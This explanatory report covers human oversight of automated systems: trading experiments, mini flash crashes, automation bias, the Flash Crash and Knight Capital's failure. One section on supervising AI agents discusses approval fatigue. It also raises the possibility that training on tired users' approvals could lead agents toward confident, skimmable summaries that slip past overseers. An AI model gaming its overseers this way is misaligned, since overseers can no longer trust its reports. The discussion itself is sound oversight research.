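An experiment can test what would happen with different traders, which market data can't show. In *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, Cartlidge and Cliff put six students and six trading programs into a simulated market for ten minutes at a time. Half of each group were buyers and half were sellers, and every student had a matching program with the same role and the same trades to make. The students earned £25 each, and the two most successful won an iPad. Cartlidge and Cliff ran 24 of these markets and excluded one because a student's screen crashed.

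Researchers varied how long the programs paused between actions, from 10 seconds down to a tenth of a second. If people and programs mixed freely, about half of all trades would be between two people or two programs.

| Time a program slept between actions | Trades between two people or two programs |
|---|---|
| 10 s | 47.5% |
| 5 s | 53.5% |
| 1 s | 54.2% |
| 0.1 s | 58.5% |

Faster programs traded more among themselves, although only the result for the fastest ones was clearly different from half. The change was gradual, with no jump at human reaction time. The programs' speed made no difference to how well the market found the right price. Whichever programs took part, prices began about 10% away from the theoretical value and ended within about 1% of it.

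The experiment tests who trades with whom, and it is weak evidence about crashes. Nobody could trade at a loss, which rules out panic selling. The programs differed in speed but all used the same trading method. The slower programs were also less slow than their sleep times suggest, because a new order or trade woke them early.

Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), in *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots*, let people choose their own trading programs in a type of market where people reliably create bubbles, paying far more for an asset than it is worth. Participants could launch, stop and replace programs at any time, and could still trade by hand. According to the University of Melbourne's summary, *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, the bubbles were just as large and just as frequent as in sessions where everyone traded by hand. Early in the sessions with programs, there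 were also flash crashes and sudden price surges, which never appeared under manual trading.

This is the best direct evidence that a slow human step prevents sudden crashes, though it had no effect on bubbles. Participants could switch a program off at any time, but that alone did not prevent the crashes. The crashes occurred only in early trading, however, and may have happened because people new to the programs used them badly.

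Speed can also help. In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) replaced some of the people in laboratory markets with programs that reacted faster to news. When these programs posted standing offers for others to accept, the market as a whole was better off than with people alone, but the programs took all of the gain.

### One large order or many fast ones

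The dispute over real mini flash crashes is about whether fast programs reacting to each other cause them at all. A simpler explanation is a single large order, which a person could place with one click. An exchange keeps a list, called the order book, of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A market order accepts whatever offers are available, starting with the best. Suppose 12 people each want to buy 100 shares, the highest bidder offers $50.00, and each of the others offers 4 cents less than the one before. If someone sells 1,200 shares with one market order, the exchange matches it with all 12 offers in turn, and the last trade is at $49.56. The price has fallen 0.88% in 11 steps within an instant, which makes this a mini flash crash.

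Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, checked how often this happens. They found 5,529 events in the shares of 478 large American companies during 2007 and 2008, and measured the biggest single jump in the best available price during each one. They report in their summary that one market order accounts for the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of events, but their detailed results are slightly weaker. A single order moved the price by 0.5% or more in 57% of falls and 60% of rises, and by the full 0.8% in 40% of falls and 45% of rises.

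The data show that gaps in the order book also matter. Goldman Sachs shares had 124 events in 2008, compared with nine for Apple. Many price levels in Goldman's order book had no offers, so an order that used up the best offer could push the price a long way. Apple's book had offers at nearly every price.

Braun and colleagues conclude that human traders can also cause mini flash crashes, and that their results don't support Johnson and colleagues' account. The results are a strong objection to treating all 18,520 events as programs reacting to each other, but they don't show that people sent the large orders, since programs send them too. They also don't explain the many events without a dominant order. Because the timestamps were accurate only to the second, Braun and colleagues had to allow two seconds per event instead of 1.5, and they couldn't see how quickly one order followed another.

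Some events in their own data look more like a common reaction. In a single second, at 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, eight mini flash crashes, all of them falls, hit the shares of six energy companies on four exchanges. No single order in one company's shares could have caused that, although one program selling a group of energy shares might have. Such clusters were unusual, as about 91% of the seconds with any event had only one.

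These events may have been precursors of the 2008 financial crisis or results of it. Johnson and colleagues found that the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and compared the events to tiny cracks in an aircraft's body that come before a larger break. Braun and colleagues also found far more events among financial companies than others, with an average of 33 each. But they attributed the late-2008 surge to large market orders, which are more likely in a crisis, so the crisis may have caused the events.

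Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the analysis for 100 heavily traded American shares in 2014 and 100 in 2021, with 81 shares in both groups. With much more precise timestamps, they found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day, 28 January. Without those, the number of events roughly doubled, to 1,017.

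Comparing these years with 2007–08 requires the looser two-second limit, which gives about 5.8 events per share per year in 2007–08, 5.9 in 2014 and 15.6 in 2021 (about 11 without American Airlines' worst day). The 2014 figure is less reassuring because it is similar to the 2007–08 figure, even though 2008 was a crisis year and 2014 was calm. However, Henrichs and colleagues included trading before and after normal hours, and many of their events came just after the market opened or closed, when there are fewer offers in the order book. The studies also covered different shares, so these rates can't show whether markets became less steady as people left them.

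Henrichs and colleagues think the main cause of the price jumps is thin liquidity, meaning too few offers in the book to absorb an ordinary order. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before a jump. The largest jumps also tended to happen after little trading, which suggests that the orders were large only compared with what was left in the book. In their view, traders cancel their offers, the book briefly empties, and the next market order moves the price sharply. They say it makes no difference whether people or programs cancel, because either can.

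The widening gap is good evidence that the book was thin. Henrichs and colleagues inferred the cancellations, because they didn't have the full order book. They also claim that it makes no difference who cancels, without considering how fast a program can do it. If many programs react to the same warning sign and withdraw their offers within the same few milliseconds, the crowding that Johnson and colleagues describe is what makes the book thin. The same event can therefore involve both thin liquidity and crowding. Turiel and Aste (2022), in *Heterogeneous Criticality in High Frequency Finance*, studied crashes that hit several shares at once and found that the small ones mostly involved shares with little trading, while large, heavily traded shares were central to the big ones. This suggests that thinly traded shares are not the only problem.

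### What happens after the price has moved

A human step would be worth little if prices always bounced back at once. In Braun and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the events had almost fully reversed after one more trade, but about 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the move after dozens of trades. Henrichs and colleagues found much the same in later years, with the outcome settled within 50 to 100 trades. Anyone who sold at the bottom of a fall has lost money whether or not the price recovers, unless the exchange cancels the trade.

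Mini flash crashes may also do wider harm. Levine and colleagues describe earlier research in which the gap between the best buying and selling prices more than doubled in the minute after a mini flash crash. They also looked at the morning of 15 October 2014, when the price of American government bonds jumped and fell back within 12 minutes for reasons that five official bodies couldn't establish. In the three minutes before the jump, there were 13 mini flash crashes in 11 different shares. Over the previous ten weekdays, the same three minutes had an average of 2.5 and never more than five.

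Levine and colleagues argue that the mini flash crashes helped cause the bond market's trouble, because programs that detected them would have moved money out of shares and into bonds. They admit they can't show this directly. Whatever was making investors nervous that morning could have disturbed both markets, and the evidence covers only that morning.

### Slow panics

People can also panic and act alike. In October 1929, when people placed every order, the Dow Jones index fell by almost a quarter in two days. The bubbles in the Melbourne experiment were just as bad when everyone traded by hand. Human behaviour is therefore most varied on ordinary days and may be least varied in a panic, when variety would help the market most.

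The mini flash crash data can't settle whether people would do better than programs, because the definition excludes anything longer than 1.5 or two seconds. A ten-minute fall caused by frightened people selling doesn't count, however large it is. If returning trading to people reduced fast events, it might also increase slow ones. The studies also don't include a modern market without programs. Henrichs and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms traded 92% of American share volume in 2019, and high-frequency firms were already active in 2006.

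Henrichs and colleagues attribute the burst of fast events in American Airlines shares in January 2021 to a short squeeze, in which investors who have sold borrowed shares have to buy them back as the price rises, which pushes it up further. Small investors had set off several squeezes that month by encouraging each other online to buy. So a human crowd, acting over days, probably triggered nearly a third of the fast events recorded for 2021.

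A slow human step might have spread those trades out, but the crowd would still have been buying. Delay helps only if some people use the extra time to reconsider and then decide differently. Researchers could measure the benefit more easily by slowing down one of two otherwise similar markets, and exchanges that deliberately delay orders come closest to doing this.

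## How well people perform when kept only as a backup

Many of the people who remain in automated systems are on the loop, meaning they watch and can step in but don't approve each action, so they add no delay. Their job is to supply independent judgement on the rare occasions when the machine is wrong. Experiments since the 1940s suggest that long spells of watching make people worse at this. In what psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem, people who watch an automated system instead of running it lose track of what it is doing and, over time, lose the skill to run it themselves.

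### The work that designers leave over

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which tends to include the hardest cases. These cases arise when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice.

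Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-judged adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An expert who has only monitored the plant for years may control it like a novice. If the readings then start to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own corrections.

Operators' knowledge of a plant also fades, and those who learn about the plant only in a classroom may never properly acquire that knowledge. Bainbridge suspected that automation in the early 1980s worked as well as it did partly because the people watching it had once done the job by hand, experience their successors would not have.

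A backup operator also lacks context. Operators who ran a plant by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act before working that out. Drivers in the takeover studies needed under three seconds on average to respond, but they could see the situation by looking at the road.

Automation can hide a fault. If a tank has a slow leak, an automatic controller keeps refilling it, so the level looks normal until the controller can't keep up. The operator also can't check the computer's decisions one by one, because it makes them faster and from more data than a person can handle. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since the operator has to judge a computer that the company installed because human judgement wasn't good enough.

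### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies. Her evidence on attention came from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who investigated in the 1940s why radar operators on long watches missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step per second. About 12 times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three, a loss of attention known as the vigilance decrement.

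Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps after two hours, so Bainbridge overstated things slightly in concluding that nobody, however motivated, can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. But a backup who misses one failure in four is a poor safeguard. HSE lets companies assume that a basic alarm and its operator will fail only one time in ten.

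An audible alarm is the obvious remedy for inattention, but someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Operators in an Ohio control room failed to notice this before the 2003 blackout. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

### Taking over when the machine fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how well people make decisions after automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules. The program only advised some participants and made the whole decision for others. When it failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide for themselves. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Under full automation,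 people could still see the facts but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss of awareness was that people had gone from using information to merely receiving it.

A later experiment with 30 people (*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 1999) separated deciding on an action from carrying it out. Letting the machine carry out the actions helped most in normal operation, but it made recovery worse when the machine failed.

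Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, looked for this pattern in 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as the machine takes on later stages of the work (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) or does more within one stage. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced people's awareness and made them perform worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began choosing what to do. On a power grid, software that picks which district to disconnect would therefore be riskier than software that only highlights an overloaded line.

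Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a real control room. Like Perrow, they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over. This is a good reason to distrust any precise estimate of the loss, but a weaker reason to expect no loss, since the explanation (less practice and less involvement) also applies to professionals.

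### Following the machine when it is wrong

A human backup can also fail through automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow the aid's advice despite contradictory evidence.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simple flight simulator to measure how often people miss events that a computer has missed and how often they follow its wrong advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers took part, half of them with a computer that monitored the flight and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and everyone also had instruments that were always right. When the computer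 missed an event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When it gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time.

An aid can still be useful. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a related NASA report, found that people with an aid did modestly better on the events it handled correctly. People with an aid miss 41% of the events it overlooks, whereas people without one miss 3% of all events. If people deal with every event the aid flags, it reduces total misses as long as it overlooks fewer than about 7% of events.

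It is a mistake to count a person backing up an automated aid as an independent second check. If the aid overlooks 5% of events and a person working alone misses 3%, multiplying the two rates gives 0.15% of events missed by both. In the experiment, however, people missed 41% of the events the aid overlooked. At that rate, both would miss about 2% of events (5% × 41%), nearly 14 times as many.

Adding a second person doesn't restore the independence. In another study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports that some people look at the right instrument and still don't notice that it contradicts the computer, so telling people to check isn't enough either.

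An organisation can hold someone accountable for failures without making them check the automation more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

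### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents have given people a new kind of backup role. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing code and running it. Many agents ask the user's permission before a risky step, which formally puts the user in the loop. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who answer such requests all day stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

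They go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of these systems weakens the attention and expertise that supervision requires. Their position paper includes no experiment of its own, and the evidence it cites varies a great deal.

For approval fatigue they cite four sources, only one of which is an experiment. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise simulated drones for four hours. The drones needed help only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and participants were distracted almost half the time. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time, so some people can let their attention wander and bring it back when it matters. The experiment also tested people who had too little to do, whereas approval fatigue comes from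 too many requests. The other three sources are a working paper about traps for AI agents, an unsigned website of programming advice, and a post by Anthropic, which sells a coding agent.

The accounts of how tedious supervision feels come from a blog post, an anonymous Reddit post and a doctor's essay on why he gave up AI note-taking. These people may well be right about their own experience, but people who write such posts are not a representative sample. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) examined how experienced developers supervise coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

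Medicine provides better measurements. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied the reminders that a clinical computer system showed to doctors and nurses. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the chance that the clinician accepted one fell by about 30%. Clinicians coped with the volume of requests by ignoring them. Users of agents may cope by approving them instead, but in either case people exercise less judgement when they receive too many requests.

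Mitchell and colleagues cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) on loss of skill. Doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of their unaided examinations before they started using AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain the drop, but it measured real work by experienced doctors.

People may adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they come. They add that training could make the problem worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

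### Traders compared with pilots

Trading firms also keep people as backups. In *Flying by the seat of their pants*, Baxter and Cartlidge (2013) ask what those firms could learn from aviation. Like pilots, traders now set up and monitor programs instead of doing the work themselves. They lose practice, and their mental picture of the market goes out of date. When a program fails, they may have to do something they have never done before, while other firms' programs try to profit from the fault.

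The speed gap between person and machine is much larger in trading than in a cockpit, so a trader can only check summaries of the results after a delay. People can miss a fault even in a slow, simple market. In the first round of Cartlidge and Cliff's experiments with students and trading programs, a software bug made the programs trade far from the sensible price, and nobody noticed until the researchers analysed the data.

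People in aviation also have more time to learn their equipment than traders do. One aircraft data link, conceived in 1975, became mandatory for some flights in Europe only in 2005, whereas traders typically introduce new algorithms every few weeks. Air traffic controllers work independently of the airlines, but a trader who spots an anomaly has a financial interest in exploiting it, which training won't remove.

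### What practice and better design can restore

The decline is partly reversible. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. Over the first 40 minutes, they missed most of that system's failures. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After the automatic system resumed the task, they caught significantly more failures than people who had never taken over. Bainbridge had similarly recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift.

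Rotation helps with fatigue, and air traffic controllers work limited periods at their screens. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest Is Best*, found that a break restored attention better than a change of task.

Training has a mixed record. In the study of two-person crews, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following bad advice) but not of omission (missing problems the automation didn't flag). Alberdi (2009) likewise warns that training doesn't address every cause of what looks like over-reliance. The history of aviation is more encouraging. *What Do We Tell Drivers* (Casner, 2019) reports that cockpit automation prevented many common crashes but caused new kinds, which airlines learned to deal with only after a concerted effort to educate pilots. However, Baxter and Cartlidge report that airline pilots were losing the ability to recover from a stall (when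 the wings stop producing enough lift) despite compulsory refresher training.

Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge advises teaching general strategies instead of set responses. She also points out that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. The cost of training is also hardest to justify for these systems.

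Displays can make people think before they agree with the computer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that, for example, asked users to make their own decision before seeing the computer's. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users liked them least. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, which gives screeners something to find and shows supervisors who is missing things. Bainbridge warns against the cruder method of making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

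All these remedies improve awareness and skill, and they can shorten an intervention considerably. In the two-minute trading example, if drills cut diagnosis from 60 seconds to 20 and the trader no longer needs 30 seconds to get permission, the intervention takes 50 seconds. If the loss starts at $1,000 and doubles every ten seconds, the firm loses $32,000 instead of $4.1 million.

If the damage is complete within one second, the same training saves nothing. The table follows Bainbridge's advice on how to divide the work.

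| Time to harm | What a well-prepared person can do |
|---|---|
| A few seconds or less | Nothing reliable, so the response has to be automatic |
| Longer, but too short to work out the cause | Carry out a heavily practised response to buy time, with automatic help if it takes many steps |
| Several minutes or more | Work out what is happening, then stabilise the system or shut it down |

For the top row, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She says nobody should build the system if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

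## Two trading failures and what the operators did

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes, and trading moved too fast for the people watching it to follow. On 1 August 2012, a software fault at the broker Knight Capital ran for 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. People there saw the trouble almost at once but couldn't find its cause.

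### The Flash Crash minute by minute

The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, or insure against a fall in it, without trading the shares. Share indexes had already lost more than 4% that day amid worry about Greek debt, then fell another 5–6% in minutes. This timeline, in New York time, follows *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the report of a joint investigation by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

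| Time | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2:32 p.m. | | A fund company chooses a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 | The program starts selling | |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency programs, which had bought some of the contracts, sell about 2,000, and the price falls 3% | |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency programs pass contracts rapidly among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7% | Many investors can't or won't buy |
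| 2:45:28 | The exchange's system pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds | |
| About 2:45 | Many firms' share-trading programs pause themselves | Traders and risk managers start deciding whether to resume |
| 2:45–3:00 | The E-Mini recovers, but some individual shares keep falling | Some firms resume, some offer less and some withdraw |
| About 3:00 | Most share prices are back to normal | Firms have checked their data and returned |
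| After the close | | Exchanges and the brokers' regulator agree to cancel the most extreme trades |

The seller made its most important decision before the sale started. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times account quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). In an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual orders with programs that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it used a program set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale went. The program finished in about 20 minutes.

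High volume usually suggests that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it was misleading. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the nine per cent rule, that volume still gave the program a reason to sell roughly 2,400 more contracts.

High-frequency firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand E-Mini contracts. They had bought about 3,300 by 2:41 and then began selling. Those purchases were less than a twentieth of what the fund company wanted to sell. *The Flash Crash*, a presentation based on detailed trading records, reports that the firms traded as they had on the previous three days. Their usual trading could absorb an ordinary sale but not one this large and fast.

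### Why a five-second pause could work

The exchange's Stop Logic system pauses trading when a price move could set off a cascade of further moves. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, explained in its response to the official findings that nobody can trade during the pause, but traders can still enter, change or cancel orders.

Five seconds is too short for a person to find out why a market is falling, though someone already watching the right screen might manage to place one order. A program that reacts within a thousandth of a second can complete 5,000 decision cycles in that time, so programs probably placed most of the new orders.

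The pause came when the E-Mini had almost run out of buyers. Standing buy orders had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30, and then to about $58 million, or fewer than 1,050 contracts. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, traders exchanged about 3,700 contracts a second. If sellers had filled the remaining buy orders at that rate and nobody had added new ones, the orders would have lasted about 0.3 seconds. With trading stopped, new buy orders could build up before sellers filled them. The pause also briefly stopped the growth in trading volume, which the sell program was following.

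The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Nothing about Greece or the companies in the index is likely to have changed in those five seconds, which suggests that the last part of the fall came from a shortage of buyers rather than bad news.

But the recovery doesn't show what caused the shortage or prove that the pause ended it. Stop Logic acts when a price has moved unusually far, which is also when bargain hunters are likely to appear. There was no otherwise identical market without a pause to compare this one with.

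### Caution that deepened the fall

The five-second pause covered the E-Mini, but individual shares kept trading. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell those shares had programmed their systems to stop after a large price move, so that people could assess the market before trading resumed. Many of these systems stopped at about 2:45.

Traders and risk managers then had to work out whether the prices on their screens were errors, whether their systems could handle the volume, and how much more their firms could afford to lose. If an exchange later cancelled some of a firm's trades, the firm could be left with half of a deal. Because so many prices had fallen together, some feared a catastrophe that they hadn't yet heard about.

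Some firms resumed trading but offered less generous prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but because volume had risen nearly tenfold, they could keep up with only some of the stocks they usually traded.

Each firm had good reasons to be careful, but together they withdrew the offers that other people's orders depended on. Orders kept arriving, many from small investors who had left instructions to sell if a share fell to a certain price. Brokers that usually filled such orders themselves began sending most of them to the exchanges. For some orders, the only prices available were stub quotes, absurd prices that trading firms post when they must quote but don't want to trade. Shares traded for as little as a cent and as much as $100,000.

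A market-wide halt would have stopped these orders too. The firms paused separately, which gave their staff time to think while everyone else kept trading in a market with fewer and fewer offers.

Human judgement also helped to end the crash. Once firms had confirmed that their data and systems were sound, they returned to the market, and most prices were normal by about 3:00. The checking and recovery took about 15 minutes, 180 times as long as the E-Mini pause. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their earlier price. But more than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from it, and the exchanges cancelled these.

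### The dispute over the cause

CME Group objected to blaming the sell program. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and that the fund company made less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The company did more than half of its selling while prices were rising.

CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but the regulators' figures support its last point. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in under six minutes afterwards. It sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, so its selling alone can't explain the crash, and the number of willing buyers mattered at least as much.

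However, total volume understates the program's importance, because high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. The CFTC and SEC also measured net trading by investors who wanted to build up or reduce a position. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts, while the buyers bought only about 50,000. The program sold 35,000, which was more than the gap of about 30,000. If everyone else had behaved the same way without it, these investors would have bought slightly more than they sold.

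In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with 22 criminal counts. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. According to Encyclopedia.pub, he placed orders worth about $200 million and modified them 19,000 times, and the CFTC considered him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between buy and sell orders. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

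Sarao's plea establishes what he did, but not how much it contributed to the crash. The alleged manipulation began in 2009, so similar orders had evidently not been enough to crash the market before. A writer in Traders Magazine compared blaming him for the crash to blaming lightning for a fire. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". He wrote this before Sarao was charged, but a nervous market, a badly chosen program and too few buyers still explain more of the crash than any one trader does.

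Finding out who did what took far longer than the crash. The official findings came nearly five months later, and the charges against Sarao nearly five years later. In May 2010, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) noted that trading took microseconds, while the collection of data to explain it was neither standardised nor fully automated. This makes it harder to hold traders to account, because a regulator can't question a trader about an order until it has found the order.

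### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. One of its systems, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To buy 500 shares, it might send five orders for 100 shares each and then stop. The fault meant it no longer kept a correct count, so it kept sending orders. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

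| Time | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | | Knight stops using a router function called Power Peg but leaves it installed, then moves the part that counts completed purchases and sales without retesting the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | | A technician installs new code on seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody notices the omission |
| 1 August, 8:01–9:30 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 e-mails about a "Power Peg disabled" error | Nobody acts on them |
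| From 9:30 | The eighth server sends orders without stopping | Senior staff see a large position building up |
| During the next 45 minutes | Orders continue | Technicians search for the fault and remove the new code from the other seven servers |
| After the removal | Power Peg starts running on those servers too | |
| About 10:15 | | Knight stops the orders |

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

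The e-mails were the best chance to prevent this. They began an hour and a half before the market opened, when the fault had not yet cost anything, and they included the name of the function that later failed. But Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the market opened either.

Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people to notice problems. It gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limit for each account, so staff had to know the limits by heart. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate on the morning of the failure. The unwanted shares were accumulating in an account that held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they were coming from.

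That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also had a control on order prices, but this didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening.

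The attempted repair was an understandable mistake, since undoing a change is an obvious thing to try when a system fails just after it. But each of these orders carried a marker that made the new code use the new function and the old code run Power Peg. Removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers therefore made them run Power Peg too.

Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

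### What an earlier stop would have saved

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. In the simplest estimate, the loss grows steadily at this rate.

This is a simplification. Knight didn't lose the money in equal amounts each second, and the final figure depended on the prices at which it got rid of its positions. Large positions also tend to cost more per share to unwind. If the position grew steadily and the cost per share grew in proportion to it, the loss after t minutes, in millions of dollars, would have grown with the square of time:

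L(t) = 460 · (t / 45)²

This formula is also only a rough guess, but it shows how much the answer depends on the assumption.

| Orders stop after | Loss at a steady rate | Saving | Loss growing with the square of time | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $0.85 million | $459 million | Under $0.01 million | $460 million |
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million | $0.2 million | $460 million |
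| 10 minutes | $102 million | $358 million | $23 million | $437 million |

An automatic limit would have been best, but even a person who took ten minutes to stop the orders would have prevented more than three-quarters of Knight's loss on either assumption.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, roughly what it had lost, on average, every 70 seconds during the failure. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, and it neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

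That rule required the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate, but certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive hadn't noticed. Knight hadn't considered in its reviews what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so the signature made the chief executive answerable but wasn't evidence that anyone had checked for that danger.

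### Stopping without a diagnosis

Faster reflexes would have made little difference in either case. In the E-Mini, nobody could have understood and reversed the final 15-second plunge while it was happening. But the price had already been falling steeply for four minutes, which might have been long enough for someone supervising the sell program to suspend it. They would only have needed to know that the program was selling regardless of price, not why the market was falling.

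Knight's staff had far longer, and they tried to repair the router while it was still connected to the market. The SEC found that technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. They may also have hesitated because disconnecting it would have interrupted service to customers. If they had been authorised to disconnect it once the account passed a fixed limit, they could have done so without first finding the fault.

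A rule of stopping when in doubt would have served Knight well, because other brokers could have handled most of its customers' orders. The rule is riskier when many firms follow it. On 6 May 2010, firms with working systems stopped at about the same time, and investors who still wanted to sell found hardly anyone to buy.

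## Automatic halts, price limits and kill switches in markets

A market-wide trading halt stops both buying and selling, unlike the separate pauses in the Flash Crash. Regulators now require such halts, along with limits that reject a bad order before it reaches an exchange. The controls are listed below in roughly the sequence they apply to an order. All are US rules except the repeat limit, which is an EU rule.

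| Control | Trigger | Action | Duration | Who restarts trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order is too large, badly priced or beyond the customer's credit | The broker's system rejects it | Until someone corrects the order or changes the limit | The broker's staff |
| Repeat limit (EU) | A strategy has run a set number of times | The firm's system disables it | No fixed time | A designated employee |
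| Price band on one share | The best price on offer reaches the edge of the band | Nobody can trade outside the band, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge | 15 seconds at the edge, then a five-minute pause | The exchange that lists the share |
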